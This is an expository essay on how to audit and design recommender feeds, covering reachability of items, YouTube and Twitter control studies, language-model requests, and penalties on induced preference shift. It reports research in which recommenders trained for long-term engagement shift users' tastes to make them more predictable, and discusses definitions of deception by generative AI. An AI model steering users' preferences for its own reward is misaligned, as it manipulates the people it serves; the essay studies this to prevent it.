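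Users' answers don't always show whether they chose for good reasons. A viewer may regret a film because it turned out to be dull, even though she had good reasons for choosing it. She may also approve of a choice she made for no good reason, as Alice would if she went to a concert out of insecurity and happened to love it. Like Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts, the test relies on the user's own endorsement, so a feed that has changed what she endorses can still pass.

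Parts of this test already exist. YouTube's surveys include the delay because they ask about earlier recommendations, but a viewer's rating of a video doesn't show whether she would feel differently if she knew why YouTube had recommended it. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, people who set binding screen-time limits were rejecting some of their future choices in advance, but they weren't rejecting particular recommendations.

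### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines fuller information more precisely. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or a choice when someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity and she has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or reaches the right conclusions. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of her would think, and an official who claimed to know could impose his own values in her name.

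Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and as manipulative if it does the same to their choices. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a supplement works, and would put it at 50 percent after studying all the evidence. A video that lowers her estimate to 20 percent is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 80 percent, because either leaves her 30 points from her considered view instead of 20. Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney asks whether the statement leads her to an option that she would, if better informed, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen.

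He asks what a fully informed version of her would endorse for her in her actual situation, not what that version would do herself. A fully informed shopper would buy the right mattress at once, but she might advise her less informed self to read reviews first.

Tarsney wrote the definitions for statements by generative AI, but they extend fairly naturally to feeds. He notes that a news channel can mislead people with true reports, for example by endlessly covering crimes committed by members of one group. A feed can do the same through the items it selects. An auditor would measure users' views before and after they used the feed, and compare them with the views that a separate, randomly chosen group endorsed after long study. The second group should be people who hadn't used the feed, since it might affect their conclusions too. The feed would fail if it tended to move users away from the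 second group's views.

Tarsney proposes this comparison for AI systems but doesn't carry it out, and he calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. If 500 people each studied one question for six hours, that would take 3,000 hours. A feed would be harder to test in some respects, because every user sees a different selection and it changes daily. Nobody is going to study all the available evidence before deciding whether to watch a twenty-second clip, so the method suits only a few serious matters, such as a vote or a medical treatment.

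To reduce the cost of human studies, Tarsney suggests training "defensive systems", AI that spots misleading content and adds context to it. Developers could train them on the results of a limited number of careful studies. But an auditor who relied on such a system would be using predictions of what people would think after reflection. Those predictions would need regular checks against real people, as do the survey answers that platforms predict from behaviour.

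Tarsney also intends his test to differ from responsiveness to reasons. He objects to definitions based on bypassing deliberation, because people often reach sensible beliefs by trusting a reliable source, so he judges an influence by the beliefs and choices it produces rather than by how it produces them. A feed that frightened a man into seeing a doctor would therefore pass if he would have endorsed the visit after studying the evidence. The same feed could fail the test that varies the facts if he would have been just as frightened without any symptoms. An auditor with a limited budget could run the varied-facts test first, since it is cheaper, to find the features that override people's reasons, and save the long studies for cases where those features affect something as serious as a vote or a medical treatment.

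## Do user controls give users control?

If autoplay overrides a viewer's reasons for going to bed, the obvious remedy is to let her turn it off. This condition is harder to meet than it may look, even though almost every platform offers controls of some kind. For the runner with the torn ligament to get marathon videos out of her feed, the platform has to offer a "not interested" button that changes the feed in the way she meant. She also has to find the button, understand what it does, and press it.

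A platform can succeed at any of these and fail at the rest. For example, a button may work perfectly but be five taps deep in a menu, and users may enjoy moving a slider that has no effect on their recommendations.

### What a user could reach

Some limits on control come from the model behind the feed, and adding user controls can't remove them. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, study these limits through reachability. A user can reach an item if some change she is allowed to make to her ratings would cause the system to recommend it. One service may let her edit all her old ratings, while another may only let her react to what it has just shown her.

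Dean and colleagues analyse a common type of recommender that represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, or vector. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the inner product of the two vectors. It then recommends the unseen items with the highest scores.

An invented catalogue has four films, each with two numbers. The first is roughly how comic the film is and the second how factual. The table shows the scores for four users.

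| User's vector | Comedy (1, 0) | Documentary (0, 1) | Horror film (−1, −1) | Comic documentary (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.8 |

The comic documentary never comes first for any user, even the third, whose tastes match it exactly. Call a user's two numbers a and b, so that the comic documentary scores 0.4 × (a + b). If a + b is positive, the larger of a and b is at least half the sum, so either the comedy or the documentary scores higher. If a + b is negative, the horror film has a positive score and the comic documentary a negative one. If a + b is zero, the comic documentary scores zero, and either the comedy or the documentary beats it unless a and b are both zero.

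On a graph, the first three films form a triangle and the fourth lies inside it. Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, when a system recommends one item at a time, an item can come first for somebody only if it is a corner of the shape made by stretching a rubber band around all the items.

Real feeds show more than one item, which makes the comic documentary easier to reach. It comes second for a user at (1, 0), and it would come first for the user at (1, 1) once she had seen the comedy and the documentary. Describing each film with more numbers can also help. If the comic documentary scored 1 on a third number and the other films scored 0, a user who cared only about the quality it measures would see the comic documentary first.

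Dean and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the MovieLens service. They counted a film as available if at least one possible user with a history of under 100 films could get it recommended. When a model represented each film with 16 numbers, their audit could confirm only about 60 percent of the films as available. With 256 numbers or more, it could confirm about 99 percent. The true figures may be higher, because the audit can miss available films. The films it could not confirm tended to have fewer and lower ratings, so a system that kept learning from its own recommendations might recommend them even less.

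Using more numbers to represent each user also makes the system harder to steer. Changing one rating moves a user's vector along a single line, so to move it freely in a model with 512 numbers, the user has to control the ratings of 512 sufficiently different films. Dean and colleagues found that simpler models let people with short histories reach more of the catalogue, while complex models let people with long histories reach more. When users could only react to five new films, they could reach slightly more of the catalogue if the five were random than if they were the five the system predicted they would like. Accurate recommendations therefore leave users somewhat less able to change what the system recommends next.

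Reachability is a low standard, because an item counts as reachable if any set of ratings would get it recommended, even ratings the user could not honestly give. Suppose the service shows two films at a time. The user at (1, 1) wants the comic documentary, which comes third for her, so she won't see it if she rates honestly. She can get it by rating documentaries as if she liked them half as much as she does. This moves her vector to (1, 0.5), where the comedy scores 1, the comic documentary 0.6 and the documentary 0.5. Dean and colleagues partly capture this problem with a measure of difficulty, based on how far her ratings must depart from the ones she has given or the ones the system predicts.

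### Control over several rounds, and other people's control

Dean and colleagues' measure covers one round of ratings, but users and recommenders respond to each other for years. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend the measure to k rounds, either forwards or backwards in time.

The forward version, future-k reachability, is defined for a user and an item j:

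future-k reachability = maximum over rating rules f₁, …, f_k of the expected value of P(A_{t+k} = j | do(O_t = f₁(A_t)), …, do(O_{t+k−1} = f_k(A_{t+k−1})))

A_t is what the system recommends in round t, and O_t is how the user rates it. A rating rule specifies how she would rate anything the system might show her. The "do" means that the formula describes what happens when she adopts the rule, as in an experiment, rather than a correlation in past data. In each of k rounds, the system shows her something, she rates it by the rule, and the system updates. The item's future reachability is its chance of appearing next if she has chosen the rules that make it most likely to appear.

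To measure past-k reachability, an auditor keeps the items a user saw in the last k rounds the same and lets her change only her ratings of them. The auditor then retrains the system on the edited history and finds the highest chance she could give a particular item of appearing now.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the two with a user whose feed is full of cat videos. If she takes up an interest in dogs and her new behaviour cannot bring dogs into the feed, her future reachability is low and she lacks control. They also conclude that the narrow feed doesn't violate her agency if rating the cat videos badly in the past would have given her a more varied feed today. This seems too quick, because if she liked the cat videos, she could have had a more varied feed only by rating them falsely, as with the comic documentary.

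They also measure stability, which concerns how much other people can change her feed. An auditor lets a second user rate things however he likes, then checks how far this can shift the first user's recommendations. This matters in practice because sellers on shopping sites post near-identical copies of a listing to push it into strangers' recommendations.

Sharma and colleagues tested two recommenders on about a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 users. One was a matrix factorisation model, as in the four-film example. The other was a recurrent neural network, which accounts for the order of people's ratings. The matrix factorisation model let users reach more but left them more exposed to other users' influence. With that model, a second user could typically change someone's recommendations either almost completely or hardly at all. Giving people five rounds instead of one increased both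 their reach and their exposure. The paper contradicts itself on whether randomness in the recommendations helps users reach things, so it supports no design advice on that point.

The trade-off makes sense, because a system that reacts strongly to ratings will react to everyone's. A change that makes a feed easier for its user to steer can therefore also make it easier for a determined stranger to steer. But Sharma and colleagues tested only two models on one set of film ratings, and they assumed mathematical users who can find the best possible rating rule. Learning how well real controls work requires testing those controls directly.

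### Two audits of the same button

The best-known field study is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, by Ricks and McCrosky (2022). They recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video YouTube suggested. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, assigned at random, in the background. The researchers then checked how closely later recommendations resembled the rejected video. The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022, according to a WIRED article quoted in infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022).

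According to the summary in DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" prevented only about 12 percent. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, 39.3 percent of whom felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations.

Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (August 2022). Their automated accounts first watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage, though never above half. Each account then repeatedly used one method to get rid of the topic: deleting videos from its history, disliking them, watching neutral news, or pressing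 one of the buttons on recommended videos. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's videos from the homepage on average.

| | Ricks and McCrosky | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed the button | Volunteers using their own accounts | Automated accounts |
| What they rejected | Any recommendation they wanted to stop | Homepage videos from a fixed list of channels on one topic |
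| What else they did | Used YouTube as they normally would | Nothing but refresh the homepage |
| Effect of "Not interested" | Prevented about 12 percent of unwanted recommendations | Removed 88 percent of the topic's videos from the homepage |

The two figures measure different things, and both could be right. A bot that rejects the first offending video, refreshes the page and rejects the next one gives YouTube a long, consistent series of complaints. A person may reject one video and watch two similar ones the next day. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers could have done this, or pressed YouTube's own buttons as well, and that either would make the results harder to interpret. Their own bots avoid these problems but don't behave like real users. The 88 percent is best read as what a patient and perfectly consistent user could achieve, and the 12 percent as closer to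 what an ordinary user gets.

YouTube objected to the Mozilla study on other grounds. A spokesperson said that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which apply to a particular video or channel and not to a whole topic, as TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* reports. This is a fair defence of the engineering but a weaker defence of the control, because the runner who presses "Not interested" on a marathon video probably wants to stop seeing marathon videos in general. If the button rejects only that video, it has worked as designed and she still has marathons in her feed. Guo and Wei found that most such buttons do not state what they will do, which suggests that she is unlikely to discover that the button does less than she intended.

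The 88 percent applies only to the homepage. In the sidebar of suggestions beside a playing video, Liu and colleagues found no strategy that significantly reduced recommendations on the topic. But watching 40 videos had barely increased the topic there, so there was little increase to reverse.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44 percent didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Those who had used it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, below "Don't recommend channel". Liu and colleagues note that their audit contradicts this ranking, but it matches Mozilla's field results. The respondents may have been reporting what happens when people use the buttons normally.

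Both studies are at least four years old, and YouTube may have changed its buttons since. The closest newer audit is Kaplan and colleagues' study of TikTok, in which rejected topics often came back once the accounts watched them again. This fits the explanation above that viewing can undo a button's effect. A platform that counts both button presses and viewing has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations*, a 2023 paper on giving users this kind of influence, proposes judging controls by their complexity and accuracy. The two YouTube audits show why a single success rate isn't enough, since it doesn't distinguish a button that works after one press from one that takes 50.

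### Controls that do nothing

Asking users whether they feel in control can be misleading, although it would be much cheaper than an audit. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in their Twitter feed should be. For some participants, it only shuffled the posts. They were still about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider.

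*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial replication, with Vaccaro among the researchers, that found a much smaller effect than the earlier one point for a slider that does nothing. The main experiment had 762 participants from a panel designed to represent American adults. Each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with no setting, a working popularity slider, a fake slider that shuffled the feed, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds also found only small effects.

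Hsu and colleagues suggest that the older study may have measured a real effect. Its participants saw only ten posts at a time, so moving even the fake slider gave them new posts to read. In the newer study, people could get new posts by scrolling.

They also tested why a fake control might please people. The evidence best supported expectation. People who moved a slider expected it to improve the feed, felt that they had controlled it, and liked the result slightly more. The evidence was against the ideas that clicking is satisfying in itself or that a shuffled feed is more fun. Another possibility was that people like having a control even if they don't use it. In the follow-up, people who had a slider and ignored it felt somewhat more in control but were no happier with the feed.

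Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that a participant felt in control from 8 to 12 percent, and using the working slider had no clearly greater effect. For an auditor, this comparison matters more than the size of the effect, because a questionnaire would not have distinguished a working control from a broken one. People might notice a fake slider after a month instead of sixty seconds, but many real settings are harder to check than a popularity slider. "See fewer posts like this" has a delayed and vague effect, and a setting that deletes personal data may never have an effect the user can see.

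Hsu and colleagues cite one case of a setting that did less than its label implied. Facebook let users restrict their information to "Friends Only" but still passed it to outside apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

### Asking for what one wants

Even a button that works well can express only a few preferences. A reader can use it to reject an angry post, but not to tell the system that she wants political arguments from people who disagree with her politely. Controls that accept requests in ordinary language could let her ask for that.

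Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show how to attach such requests to an ordinary recommender. (Carroll and Foote also worked on the paper with the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.) They keep the usual weighted sum of predicted clicks, comments and so on, and add one term:

new score = usual score + (weight of the request × predicted fit between the item and the request)

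In the earlier example, the calm post scored 0.40 and the angry one 0.70. Suppose the reader asks for "respectful posts", and the system rates the calm post's fit with this request at 0.9 and the angry post's at 0.2. If the request has a weight of 0.2, the scores become 0.58 and 0.74, and the angry post still comes first. If the weight is 1, they become 1.30 and 0.90, and the calm post comes first. The order changes once the weight passes about 0.43. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides how much the request counts. That would usually be the company, though Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could easily let users set it.

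The hard part is predicting how well each item fits a request. A language model could read and judge every item, but a large platform has billions of them and would have to repeat the process for each new request. Carroll and colleagues therefore use large language models only for training. They had one model write requests that film viewers might make, such as "Never recommend me war movies", and another score how well particular films matched them. They used 220,000 of these judgements to train a smaller system that turns each request and each film into a vector, so that the inner product of the two approximates the second model's score. The system can compute the film vectors in advance. When a user types a request, it computes one new vector and can compare it with the whole catalogue almost instantly.

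A language model that only reorders the candidates left after a recommender's initial filtering can't add new ones. If a woman who has never watched a history lecture asks for one, there may be none among the candidates. If her request also guides the initial filtering, the recommender can include lectures.

Carroll and colleagues tested user controls with simulated users. They picked pairs of people from MovieLens and tried to turn one person's recommendations into the other's, using either genre and decade filters alone or those filters plus written requests. The filters alone closed most of the gap when the two people's recommendations were far apart. The requests then closed roughly 30 to 45 percent of the remaining gap. A language model wrote the requests and could see the target list, which made the task easier than it is for a person with only a vague idea of what she wants.

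The human test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus a box for requests. Carroll and colleagues report these averages, the first three on a seven-point scale:

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| How controllable the system was | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| How easily they could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
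| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Share of recommended films they had already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Share of recommended films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The experiment did not include a box where typing had no effect, so expectation could explain some of the improvement in the first three rows, as with the fake sliders, but not the fall in films participants had already watched. The participants were keen film-goers, and some were personal contacts of the researchers. A language model also has much more information about well-known films than it would about a post someone wrote a minute ago.

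Written requests raise problems that buttons don't. A language model classifies posts as "respectful" by standards the user never sees. She can check whether the posts she gets seem respectful to her, but not which respectful posts the system wrongly left out. She may also want less precision than the system offers. One participant started with a detailed request, then decided she didn't want "exactly what I want" and made it vaguer. And nobody can put all their preferences into words, which is why Carroll and colleagues keep the predicted clicks in the formula. What people say they want can still conflict with what they watch, but the balance between the two is now set by a visible number.

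Platforms' own controls were mostly cruder when Wu and colleagues described them in 2026. Settings such as TikTok's personalisation options often worked as on/off switches. Wu and colleagues' mock-up also let users choose whether recent or older behaviour should count for more. That would suit the father with the nursery songs, who could make last month's behaviour count for less without deleting it. Other researchers have used language models to build custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. They concluded that people should be able to make small changes while reading the feed, instead of building it as a separate task beforehand.

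### An agent that works for the user

All these controls leave the platform in charge of the recommender. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* for replacing the platform's recommender with a language-model agent, a program that would find and choose content for the user. They say current recommenders damage the world's information environment by keeping people under surveillance, concentrating power in a few companies, and weakening users' agency. They argue that an agent could match people with content they want while better respecting their privacy and autonomy.

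The reader of angry posts illustrates the appeal of an agent. A recommender built on clicks needs a record of what she and millions of others have clicked on. An agent could start from what she tells it, and a language model can judge whether a post fits her description without knowing who else liked it. If she dislikes the agent's choices, she can tell it, and if it belongs to her and not to the platform, she could replace it without losing her connections to friends there. She could then set the weight in Carroll and colleagues' formula herself.

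Whether agents would deliver this depends on who runs them and what they can see. An agent can't read billions of posts for one person, any more than a platform can, so somebody else would have to narrow them down first. If the platform does that, its ranking target still determines what the agent can choose from. If a handful of AI companies ran most agents, they would learn people's stated hopes and worries, which are at least as private as clicks, and power would move to new companies without becoming less concentrated. These objections apply less to an agent that runs on the user's own device and can search the platform's whole catalogue, so the moral case is strongest for that version. But platforms would also have to do the most to support it, by opening their catalogues to programs that ignore their ranking.

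Carroll and colleagues' approach gives up this independence to be more practical. It fits into existing systems and costs little to run, and the company keeps everything else, including the data.

### Does it matter that few people use controls?

The usual objection to user controls is that hardly anyone uses them. Carroll and colleagues make this point about existing controls, citing a 2025 review of industry experience by Tom Cunningham and others. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, whose authors include several industry researchers, lists "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems.

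Estimates of how many people use controls vary widely with how researchers count. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 56 percent of YouTube users knew about "Not interested", and 82.8 percent of those had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46 percent of everyone surveyed. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, 28 to 32 percent of people shown a slider used it during their minute of browsing. Among those browsing their own Twitter feeds, 60 to 67 percent did.

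These numbers are consistent with the claim that use is rare, because surveys count someone who has pressed a button once in her life as a user. A viewer who watches four videos a day and presses "Not interested" five times a year would give the system about 1,460 records of her viewing and five of her objections, or nearly 300 to one. Carroll and colleagues say that platforms use signals from controls and surveys to some extent, but are limited by how few there are.

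Low use doesn't prove that people are content, as the objection assumes. Many YouTube users didn't press a button because they had never heard of it. Others had tried the controls and decided they did nothing, and if Mozilla's 12 percent figure is about right, giving up was reasonable. Pressing a button also takes a moment now for a small improvement later, which the user may never notice. And most people keep a service's default settings, so although most participants in the experiment on X were already using its default feed, we can't tell how many would have chosen it.

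A platform could test which explanation is right by randomly giving some users a control on the feed itself and others the same control four taps away. If 30 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second use it, effort explains most of the low use. The platform could also ask a third group to make a one-time choice between the default feed and the alternative, with neither selected in advance. If most choose the default after a fair description of both, that is decent evidence that they like it, though years on the platform may have shaped how much control they expect. Most participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment set screen-time limits, but the tool was put in front of them, so the result is weak evidence about a setting buried in a menu. It does show that low use of today's controls is a poor guide to how many people would use a good one.

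Controls that need less repetition would help. If a system remembers that a viewer said "no betting videos", the viewer doesn't need to press a button every evening. The Letterboxd users did not find typing requests significantly more effort than using filters alone (3.6 against 3.4 out of 7), but they had agreed to spend the time and received a $20 gift card for it.

A control can also be worth having when people seldom use it. Someone who decides to give up gambling may need to remove betting videos from his feed only once, but it matters a great deal that the control works then. On this view, a control should be judged by whether it works for the people who want a change, which should be tested through audits rather than inferred from usage statistics.

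User controls don't excuse a default feed that regularly harms people. If 5 percent of viewers change their settings, the other 95 percent still get the feed the company chose. The same is true when the law requires the company to offer an alternative feed but viewers have to switch to it themselves. The company can point to a working control when one of the 5 percent complains, but the control isn't evidence that the other 95 percent agreed to what they see, especially if the company knows that half of them have never heard of it.

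## Can the conditions replace a ranking target, or only limit one?

The four conditions can rule out some feeds, but very different feeds may satisfy all four. Even a company whose controls all work still needs a way to order the items in its default feed.

### Two feeds that both pass

Suppose a woman follows 300 accounts on an app that could show her either of two feeds. The chronological feed puts the newest post first. The personalised feed ranks posts by how likely she is to call them worth her time, and it predicts this only from a short profile that she can read, edit and clear. The app describes both feeds accurately. Neither feed autoplays videos, and in tests of both, her choices follow the facts she cares about.

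The four conditions give no reason to prefer the chronological order or the personalised one in either of these cases. At six one morning, a user's sister announces her pregnancy. By nine, 80 newer posts have arrived, so the announcement is 81st in the chronological feed, but it is first in the personalised one. The next day, the council closes the user's road. The notice is at the top of the chronological feed because it was posted a minute ago, but it is 40th in the personalised feed because the user seldom finds council notices worth her time.

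The app could let her choose between the feeds, but the company still has to set the default and decide which feeds to offer. The personalised feed also has a ranking target, and ranking posts by "worth her time" would give a different order from ranking them by "taught her something".

The conditions make more sense as minimum standards than as a score to maximise. If the company picked the feed that scored highest on them, it could end up with an empty page, which would be easy to explain, leave nothing to reverse and never bypass anyone's reasons.

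### A limit or a penalty

Designers can combine a concern about influence with a ranking target in two ways. They can set a limit that no feed may exceed, or they can subtract a penalty from a feed's score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare these for AI agents that might damage their surroundings while doing a task. They write the penalty like this:

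total reward = task reward − β × distance from a baseline

The number β sets how much the distance matters. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because limits are too rigid. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while saving a few seconds doesn't justify knocking over a vase.

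In an invented example, a calm feed earns 10 points of engagement and shifts users' tastes by 1, and an angry feed earns 14 and shifts them by 4. If β, the weight subtracted for each point of shift, is 1, the angry feed wins 10 to 9. If β is 2, the calm feed wins 8 to 6. But if the angry feed's engagement then rises to 30, it wins 22 to 8. A limit of 2 on the shift would exclude the angry feed however much engagement it earned.

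A penalty therefore permits influence when a feed is popular enough to outweigh it. That seems wrong for transparency and control, because people's enjoyment of a feed doesn't excuse a false explanation or a button that doesn't work. Changes in taste, however, come in degrees, and people welcome some of them. A strict limit on lasting change would forbid even a French course. Limits probably suit transparency and control, while a penalty may suit gradual changes in what people like.

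### Penalising the predicted change

To penalise a change in taste, a company must predict it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to make that prediction before launching a new recommender.

The company trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, to predict each user's next choice. The model estimates what the user currently prefers, then applies an assumed rule about how preferences lead to choices. The company can then simulate the new recommender: the recommender proposes a list, the model predicts which item the user picks and how her preferences change, and the process repeats. The simulation forecasts how people's tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

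A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad, and Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They name a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from these with suspicion. An earlier abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, calls the safe area a trust region. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would happen if the user saw random recommendations, which they call natural. They then train the recommender to maximise this sum over time:

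value by her current preferences + w₁ × value by her starting preferences + w₂ × value by the preferences she would have after random recommendations

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the calm feed scored 6 by both the reader's starting values and the values it left her with, while the angry feed scored 4 by her starting values and 8 by the values it left her with. If random recommendations would have left her valuing a calm post at 6 and an angry one at 4.5, then weights of 1 give the calm feed 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 and the angry feed 8 + 4 + 4.5 = 16.5. Weights of 0.2 give the calm feed 8.4 and the angry feed 9.7, so the angry feed wins. The formula would treat the listener who came to love string quartets the same way, so weights high enough to rule out the angry feed would also rule out the recommendations that changed her taste. Carroll and colleagues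 accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, and they don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed.

They tested the method on simulated users. The table gives the average total value of each recommender's choices, measured by three sets of preferences.

| | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
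| By starting preferences | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| By preferences after random recommendations | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Total | 9.7 | 6.3 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users towards tastes that made them easier to predict. Users liked its recommendations at the time, but those recommendations had no value according to their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.5 to 5.3, a drop of about 30 percent that few companies would consider small.

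These results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. Such a model may be good enough for choosing the better of two recommenders, but it is much less suitable for enforcing a limit, which depends on the size of the shift.

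The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, because its users became more predictable when they had certain tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people may change in more complicated ways, and that nobody had yet measured how much this kind of manipulation happens in practice.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar and co-workers take a different approach, which doesn't penalise changes in taste but stops the recommender from gaining by them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), they draw the causes of an agent's reward as a diagram. For a feed, it has two paths:

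- recommendation → click now
- recommendation → user's tastes → later clicks

Ordinary long-term training counts all the later clicks that recommendations lead to, including those that come from changing the user's tastes. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't come from changing the user's tastes. To calculate later clicks, the designer uses the tastes the user would have had under some default, such as random recommendations, regardless of what the system showed her.

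Suppose a week of angry posts would raise the reader's value for them from 4 to 9, while she values calm posts at 6 throughout. Ordinary training gives two angry weeks 4 + 9 = 13 points and two calm weeks 12, so it favours the angry feed. The path-specific calculation keeps her value for angry posts at 4 in the second week. The angry feed then scores 8, and making her angrier no longer raises the score.

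Farquhar and colleagues call tastes "delicate" because it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately steering them. Their main illustration is an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river, and the agent could push him in. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round. But if the person falls in for some other reason, even because the agent accidentally bumped into him, the agent takes the short path.

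Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, but it is less attractive in a feed. If the recommender accidentally makes a reader angrier, it can then use her new taste to choose posts, and it will serve her more angry ones.

Their simulation of a recommender shows how such accidents happen. Ten types of user gradually became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop this drift in their tastes, and it didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people the same topics whether or not it gains from changing their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if tastes are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They say stability is hard to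 prove.

The designer also has to decide which parts of the user are delicate. In the simulation, users' tastes counted as delicate but their loyalty (how often they came back) did not, on the view that it is acceptable for a company to earn loyalty through good service. A user who is trying to cut down on scrolling might consider loyalty delicate too.

Removing the path through tastes addresses part of the concern about manipulation. The recommender would no longer choose posts because they change tastes, which is the kind of explanation Pepp and her co-authors look for. But the path from recommendation to immediate click remains, so the recommender would still be rewarded that night for showing a clip that stops just before its ending. The method therefore does little for responsiveness to reasons.

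### Well-being within five limits

Kanwal and Tran offer the most complete design that combines a target with limits. Their model of Constructive Alignment tracks several things at each step t:

- xₜ, the state of the world, including the user's circumstances
- θₜ, her preferences, from passing wants through goals and long-term commitments to general values
- bₜ, her beliefs about the world
- aₜ, what the AI system does, such as recommending a video
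- mₜ, how it presents this, such as with autoplay or a list of choices

The system's action, a, and its presentation, m, help determine the next state of the world and the user's next preferences and beliefs. Keeping a and m separate helps an auditor, because a company can fix a bad autoplay setting without retraining its ranking model.

The system then tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, within five limits.

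| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't create too much conflict between her wants, goals, commitments and values |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she doesn't wish things had gone differently by more than a set amount |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close enough to where a baseline would have taken them |
| Epistemic integrity | On average, factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences don't grow |
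| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

These limits could not replace transparency, because giving no explanation wouldn't violate epistemic integrity, though giving a false one might. Of the five, empowerment comes closest to requiring control, and it is the only one without a formula.

The formula for bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under the baseline policy, π₀:

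Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ] under π and E[θₜ] under π₀

The system must keep the sum of all the gaps, Δ(0) + … + Δ(T), within a budget B, and each gap within a maximum, δ. Suppose the reader values angry posts at 4 and would keep doing so under the baseline. The budget is 6 and the maximum gap is 1.5. The table shows the gaps that two feeds produce over four weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum |
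|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual feed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Sudden feed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

Both feeds stay within the budget. The gradual feed fails in week 4 because its gap is 2, although it never changed her by more than 0.5 in a week. The sudden feed changed her by 1.4 in its first week and still passes. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits her distance from the baseline. To limit speed, they would have to compare each week with the one before.

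The formula also takes the average before measuring the distance, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a feed is equally likely to move the reader's value from 4 to 7 or to 1, her expected value is still 4 and the gap is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would avoid this.

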